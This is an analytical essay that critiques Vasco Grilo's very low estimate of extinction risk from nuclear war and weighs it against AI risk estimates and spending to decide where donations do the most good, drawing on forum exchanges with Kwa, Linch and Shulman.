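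As with volcanoes, Grilo took this number from the million-year lifespan of a typical mammal species. A commenter named Michael objected that this gives the risk in an average year, but Grilo needs the risk in a year without enough food. Michael said one could use the same reasoning to "prove" that nuclear war adds no risk, because the chance of extinction would be one in a million with or without it.

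Grilo replied that humans would be as likely to go extinct as a random mammal species only during a food shortage. The world produced about 3,500 kilocalories per person per day in 2010, nearly twice the minimum people need, so he thinks our risk is normally much lower.

This deals with the paradox but not the main objection, because a random mammal species in a random year isn't going through a worldwide famine. Suppose a species meets a crisis on that scale once every 10,000 years, and species die out only in such crises. A lifespan of a million years then implies a 1% chance of extinction per crisis. Ord's 5 × 10⁻⁶ would require about a 0.9% chance of extinction given a shortage, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.0131 × 0.0422). So the lifespan of mammal species is compatible with both Ord's figure and Grilo's.

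There are better reasons to think that 0.9% is too high. Unequal food distribution makes famine worse but extinction less likely. If the food supply averaged 1,000 kilocalories per person per day, some people would survive only if others got less than an equal share. Xia and colleagues' results also suggest that Australia's output of major crops and fish would be 24% above normal in the second year, even with 150 Tg of soot.

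Luisa Rodriguez concluded that a collapse of civilisation would be very unlikely to lead fairly directly to extinction, even if a nuclear winter and widespread destruction killed 90% of people and left 800 million alive. Survivors could use leftover supplies while they learned to produce food, and many people already farm for subsistence. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

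In one calculation, Rodriguez assumes 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, that chance rises to 45%. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez notes that any correlation would make extinction more likely. A nuclear winter would affect many groups at once, though not all regions equally. Her arguments suggest that extinction is very unlikely after a nuclear winter, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

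Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 Tg of soot would bring a 0.001% to 0.01% risk of human extinction. This is only one scientist's guess, but it is about extinction itself. Grilo considers his own number compatible with Oman's range because his threshold is only 84.2 Tg. If Oman's range applied to every shortage, the inside-view estimate would rise to between 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's result, but still about 90 to 900 times lower than Ord's figure for direct extinction.

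### Combining the two estimates

Grilo's final number is the geometric mean of the inside-view estimate and the prior from past wars, which means multiplying the two and taking the square root:

√(6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

This is 1/93 of the inside-view estimate, whereas an ordinary average would be about half of it. The two inputs also contradict each other. Nuclear war is one kind of war, so the risk of extinction from it can't exceed the risk from all wars, yet the inside-view estimate for nuclear war is 8,700 times the prior for all wars.

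A geometric mean gives a very low input a lot of influence, and the war prior is too sensitive to Grilo's choice of method to deserve that influence. If he had used fewer than 84 of his fitted distributions, the prior would have been zero, and so would the final number, regardless of the nuclear model's result. If he had instead used a prior of 8.98 × 10⁻¹², from his later analysis of the 32 worst years, the final number would be 12 times higher. The inside-view estimate is a better guide than the prior, even though its last step is weak.

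### Can anyone be this sure?

Several commenters thought no method could justify a number as low as 5.93 × 10⁻¹². Thomas Kwa asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on independent topics and expect to be wrong only once. Grilo thought this argument was too general, because it would also count against reasonable estimates, such as an astronomically low chance of a person naturally growing to 10 metres. He said that when a risk is hard to model, it is more uncertain but not necessarily higher.

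Kwa then argued that a risk estimate used for setting priorities should work like betting odds and average over everything that might be true. If there's a 10% chance the risk is above 0.001% and a 90% chance it's practically zero, the estimate should be at least 0.0001%. Grilo agreed, but expected his estimate to remain astronomically low. To hold both views, he has to put the chance that the annual risk is 0.001% or more below about 1 in 1.7 million.

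Kwa's other example was the financial crisis. In 2007 a standard model of mortgage-backed securities would have given about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of the defaults that followed, and bankers who raised this to 10⁻¹⁹⁸ to be safe would have been just as wrong. Grilo answered that he had used 111 models of war deaths rather than a single one. He also said that for the superforecasters to be right, his estimate would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk, which would really surprise him.

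Kwa was right not to find it surprising. When a model gives a tiny risk, almost all of the real risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Grilo's 111 models do little to reduce that possibility, because he fitted them all to the same record of past wars.

Grilo also answers that the one-in-a-million step already allows for unknown dangers, and that his estimate would be orders of magnitude lower without it. He adds that unknown factors might just as well make the risk smaller. But an estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² can fall by at most that amount, while it can rise by a million times as much, so uncertainty about the model tends to raise the average.

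Stephen Clare made a related point about the war prior, which implies one extinction in more than 15 trillion years. Clare thought this rate was too low, given the war in Ukraine, the tension over Taiwan and an arsenal of 12,000 warheads. Grilo replied that the prior wasn't his best guess, and that people have poor intuitions about very small probabilities. Both replies are reasonable, but the prior still makes up half of his final calculation.

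In the comments under *The Precipice Revisited*, Linch doubted probabilities below one in a billion. About 4 billion species have ever existed, so even if conflict had never wiped one out, Linch argued, the record couldn't support a much lower number. Grilo answered that similar reasoning would give someone born in 2024 a one in a million chance of growing taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The distribution of human heights shows that the real chance is far lower.

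Linch replied that we rule out such a giant because of what we know about muscles, food, oxygen and lifespans, not because of a curve, which is less reliable on its own. By Linch's rough calculation, a normal distribution makes a height of 242 cm extremely unlikely for anyone born in 2024, but Linch would not have bet against it at a million to one. Another commenter pointed out that several people born since 1980 have grown taller. Grilo declined the bet and said he had meant much greater heights. He added that his method uses only the most extreme cases, so it wouldn't have ruled out 242 cm, the height of the 33rd tallest person on record.

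That is a fair defence of the method for heights close to the record. But extinction is about 100 times worse than the worst year in Grilo's conflict data, and for an event that far outside the data he needs the kind of physical reasons that Linch listed.

Even modest doubt about Grilo's number greatly raises the estimated risk. If we give a 10% weight to the superforecasters' median of 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ a year and a 90% weight to Grilo's number, the average is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. That is some 60,000 times Grilo's estimate, but about one-fourteenth of Ord's figure for direct extinction. Grilo objects to this kind of averaging because the weight a model deserves depends partly on what it predicts, and a high risk of extinction doesn't fit the record of past wars. That is a good reason to give the superforecasters' median a weight below 10%. But to keep the average within twice Grilo's number, that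 weight would have to be below about 1 in 600,000, and nothing in the evidence on soot, food or survivors justifies that much confidence.

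## Does a lower nuclear risk strengthen the case for working on AI?

Grilo's advice to fund work on AI risk instead of nuclear risk rests on two comparisons. He estimates the extinction risk from AI at 0.001% a year, which is 1.69 million times his estimate for nuclear war. He also estimates that the world spends 35.4 times as much on reducing nuclear risk as on reducing AI risk. Together, these estimates imply that the extinction risk per dollar already spent on reducing it is 59.8 million times as high for AI as for nuclear war.

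Donors can use that ratio to judge where the next dollar does the most good only if a given percentage increase in spending on either risk reduces that risk by the same percentage. Grilo expects the true advantage of the best AI grants to be far smaller than the ratio suggests, because nuclear work also has indirect benefits. But he thinks it would be "super hard" for nuclear work to be tractable enough to reverse the ranking.

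### A new species or another machine?

Grilo's figure for AI risk starts from one in a million, which is based on the lifespan of mammal species and is also used in the last step of his nuclear model. He thinks this is the right comparison because of an analysis by Jacob Steinhardt, which found that most extinctions were caused by a natural disaster or the arrival of another species. A new species is dangerous if the existing one has had no chance to adapt to it and if it can spread without the existing one's help. Advanced AI could fit that description, and Grilo sees natural selection favouring AIs over humans as the greatest danger. He then raised the figure tenfold for "inside view considerations", which he didn't explain.

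Grilo based his estimate of the risk from war on past deaths. He applies the same record to AI, arguing that an AI war or an AI terrorist attack wouldn't kill everyone, so most of the AI risk he estimates must come from AIs outcompeting humans.

One forum commenter asked whether the war method could also prove AI harmless. Someone could count the people killed by machines in traffic and factory accidents, find that they are a tiny share of the population, and conclude that AI, as another machine, almost certainly won't kill us all. This would wrongly group advanced AI with cars. Similarly, people who worry about extinction through war have in mind a kind of war that doesn't belong with earlier ones. Grilo agreed that advanced AI shouldn't be grouped with cars, but replied that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car crashes are to AI.

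He is right about that, but most of the gap still comes from his choice of category. If he had also started from the mammal rate for nuclear war, his AI figure would be only ten times his nuclear one. The mammal rate covers every cause of extinction, so it is a high starting point for both risks. Another forum user objected that the lifespans of mammal species have little bearing on AI, because there was no significant technology for nearly all of the last million years. The user thought a closer precedent was *Homo sapiens* wiping out less intelligent hominids. That precedent fits Grilo's picture of AI as a competing species, but it suggests a much higher risk than one in a million.

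### The ranking without the tiny number

Donors who rejected Grilo's nuclear estimate could still have put AI first in 2024. Ord's figures imply that AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war over the century. With the superforecasters' nuclear figure and Grilo's AI figure, AI is only 2.8 times as dangerous, but less money is spent on reducing AI risk, so the risk per dollar spent is about 99 times as high for AI. The figure from the tournament's nuclear experts makes nuclear war more than four times as dangerous as AI, but even then the risk per dollar spent is 8 times as high for AI.

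In the last two cases, AI's lead comes mostly from the spending ratio, which is uncertain. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours guessed that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, adjusted for quality. Grilo fitted a lognormal distribution to that range and used its mean, $4.04 billion. For AI he counted $114 million in 2023, made up of $79.8 million from grantmakers and the US National Science Foundation, $32 million from companies and $2 million from individual donors.

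A commenter called the nuclear range "entirely made up" and said that a similar guess for AI, including the cost of government regulators, might also be in the billions. The commenter also argued that donors should look mainly at what other donors fund, and that although governments spend heavily on nuclear security, there is almost no civil society funding and "many obvious things are not done". Grilo replied that one should expect returns to diminish as total spending rises, since otherwise governments would fund the neglected projects themselves. The commenter considered this the crux, arguing that much of the most valuable work consists of advising, challenging or lobbying governments, which governments can't pay for.

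I find the commenter more convincing here. 80,000 Hours estimated that philanthropic spending on nuclear risk in 2021 was $57 million to $190 million, roughly what grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2023. If only donations count, the 35-fold advantage disappears.

By Grilo's own reasoning, the case for working on AI because it is neglected has mostly disappeared. He expected AI risk to become much less neglected over the next few decades, but it took less than three years. The main funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These sums count some money twice, and the largest item for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is for catastrophic risks in general. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

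The 2026 total cuts the ratio of nuclear to AI spending from 35 to about 2, if nuclear spending is held at $4.04 billion. AI's lead per dollar then falls from a factor of 99 to 6 with the superforecasters' nuclear figure, while nuclear war leads by a factor of 2 with the nuclear experts' figure. Grilo's very low estimate of nuclear risk therefore matters more to the ranking now than when he published it.

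Little money was at stake in any case. Grilo counted $15.3 million in nuclear grants made over several years and influenced by funders aligned with effective altruism. That is less than 1% of the AI grants expected for 2026 alone.

### Carl Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long argued against treating nuclear war as a direct extinction risk, agreed with much of the post. He thinks Ord's nuclear figure is too high and that concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks. He previously favoured giving nuclear risk less than 1% of the additional resources he would give AI. But he objected that Grilo's question "misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons", because that risk is indirect.

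A war could largely destroy Russia and the NATO economies, along with their semiconductor supply chains, without causing a severe nuclear winter. International cooperation might then break down, and the better features of modern liberal democracy might not return. A state with a large hidden bioweapons programme might release its whole arsenal while defences against disease had collapsed. China might be left to dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived, which would make it more likely that a single dictator's values became permanent.

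Grilo replied that near-term extinction risk leaves out most of the existential risk from AI too. Shulman answered that extinction risk and existential risk are "wildly closer" for AI. Grilo also cited his calculation that another capable species would probably evolve if we died out, whereas extinction by AI would arguably mean losing control of the future for good. This argument doesn't address Shulman's main scenario, in which people survive under a permanent dictatorship.

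Grilo had a better argument about what donors should do. He thought it would be a suspicious convergence if projects chosen to limit the direct damage of a nuclear war were also the best way to limit its indirect effects. Most of the $15.3 million went to research on nuclear winter and food, which would do little to stop a dictator from using AI to stay in power. Someone worried about that could study permanent totalitarianism directly, or look for ways to make China more democratic. Shulman didn't really disagree, saying that highly leveraged ways to prevent nuclear war could matter a great deal to future generations but were "extremely scarce".

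They differed more on the size of the risk. Grilo said he wouldn't be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing an AI lock-in this century were below 10⁻⁸. He pointed out that a paper Shulman had co-written on lock-in dealt mainly with whether it is feasible, not how likely it is. Shulman replied that he didn't consider lock-in remote if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of AI.

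The forecasts in Grilo's own model make 10⁻⁸ hard to defend. They imply about a 3% chance of a war with more than 1,000 detonations before 2050. For the added risk to stay below 10⁻⁸, such a war would have to raise the chance of lock-in by less than 1 in 3 million. If it raised that chance by one percentage point, the added risk would be about 3 in 10,000. Grilo's AI extinction risk is 2.6 in 10,000 over the same 26 years, so the indirect effects of nuclear war could be as large as the AI risk he wants donors to focus on.

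The one percentage point is only an illustration, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a war might also delay AI or push the survivors to cooperate. Grilo noted that little research exists on whether it matters if a democracy or a dictatorship develops powerful AI, and Shulman agreed that journals had published little on it. Grilo also asked for evidence about the bioweapons scenario, but Shulman didn't provide any in his brief follow-up.

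Grilo warned of a pattern in which people first argue from relatively well-understood dangers, such as famine, and turn to more obscure ones when those prove small. The warning is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to Shulman, who had doubted the direct risk all along.

### What nuclear work is worth funding?

Grilo would judge nuclear projects by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as one might judge a health programme. He draws on *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley make a similar proposal for governments. They argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. A prominent longtermist argument would require cutting existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it.

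Some nuclear work does well by this standard. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) estimated that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals prevents death and ill health 5,250 times as cost-effectively as the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Grilo guessed that the true figure was 1% of that, or 52.5 times. CEARCH estimated that a pilot study of an emergency food source was only 14 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, before any such discount.

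Grilo would also prioritize food distribution over new ways of producing food, such as seaweed farming or making protein from methane. In his model, the annual chance of a nuclear war that leaves the world without enough calories is 0.055%. In most nuclear wars there would be enough food, and people would starve because it didn't reach them. A reviewer replied that new food sources would help if international trade stopped. Grilo answered that extra food would not help poor importing countries much if nobody shipped it to them.

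But a commenter pointed out that production affects distribution, since governments confident of producing enough food would be less likely to ban exports. Grilo accepts that production becomes crucial in the worst cases. With 150 Tg of soot, everyone would be short of food even if it were shared equally, and the 4,400 detonations in that scenario would badly disrupt trade.

### Is preventing extinction worth so much?

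Grilo's reasoning also weakens the case for AI work, since his estimate of AI risk is 105 times lower than Ord's. In June 2024 he also denied that reducing near-term extinction risk is astronomically cost-effective.

Grilo rejects estimating the lives a donation saves by multiplying the reduction in risk by the expected number of future lives. By that method, if a dollar lowers the risk by 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ and the future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² lives in expectation, that dollar would save about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. He argues that preventing extinction doesn't make a vast future correspondingly more likely, because most of the probability would move to futures only slightly better than extinction. In his extreme example, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

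A commenter called Fin answered with the analogy of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can escape only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. Surviving that week gives the castaway decades of life, not just one more week. Grilo replied that, even if the future is similarly all-or-nothing, he would expect only an infinitesimal increase in the chance of the best outcomes. He asked for examples of interventions whose estimated benefits last more than a few centuries.

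Grilo's own low risk estimates favour the raft. If the annual risk of extinction is normally one in ten million, humanity can expect to last millions of years once it gets through a dangerous decade. That future would contain far fewer than 10⁵² lives, but it would last far longer than one extra year.

He also doubts that it would necessarily be bad for AIs to outcompete humans. He cares about total welfare, and thinks AIs might produce more of it than humans. This weakens his contrast between AI and nuclear war, because that contrast assumed that human extinction caused by AI would be a permanent loss.

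### Newer estimates of AI risk

The estimate of one in ten million is Grilo's own revision, also from June 2024. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he put the risk of human extinction from all causes at 10⁻⁷ a year over the next decade. He paid €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay him back twice that, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives 2027. Before the bet, 78% of Grilo's donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but by then he thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare.

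The new figure starts from the same mammal lifespan as the old one. In February he multiplied the one in a million by ten, but this time he divided it by ten because humans "currently have tight control of AI development". He based this hundredfold change on judgement rather than a new model. In other forum comments he put the risk at 10⁻⁶ or even 10⁻⁷ for a whole decade. He says he would raise it substantially if AI killed a million people in a year, or if someone built a model with empirical inputs that gave a high risk.

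Many people who work on AI give figures thousands of times higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause it. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, so Grilo's "tight control" is a weak reason to expect low risk in the years ahead.

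Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a "p(doom)" mean literal extinction, while others include wider disasters. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One attendee put extinction alone below 10%. People who consider the danger negligible rarely attend such summits, so the median probably overstates what experts in general believe.

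Hubinger's figure works out to at least 1% a year. Nobody has a model that justifies it, but giving it even a 1% weight yields an annual risk of 0.01%, ten times Grilo's estimate from February 2024. Kwa recommended the same averaging for nuclear war.

The table combines these AI figures with different nuclear ones. Numbers above 1 favour AI, and the last two columns adjust for spending.

| Nuclear figure | AI figure | AI risk divided by nuclear risk | Per dollar, 2023 AI spending | Per dollar, 2026 AI grants |
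|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | Grilo, February 2024 | 1.69 million | 59.8 million | 3.7 million |
| Ord | Ord | 105 | 3,700 | 230 |
| Superforecasters | Hubinger, 1% a year | 2,900 | 104,000 | 6,400 |
| Superforecasters | Grilo, February 2024 | 2.8 | 99 | 6 |
| Superforecasters | Grilo, June 2024 (at most) | 0.03 | 1 | 0.06 |

Given 2026 spending and the superforecasters' estimate of nuclear risk, the cases for working on AI and on nuclear risk are equally strong if AI risk is about 1.6 in a million per year. Grilo's estimate of AI risk was six times higher than this threshold in February 2024 and 16 times lower than it by June.
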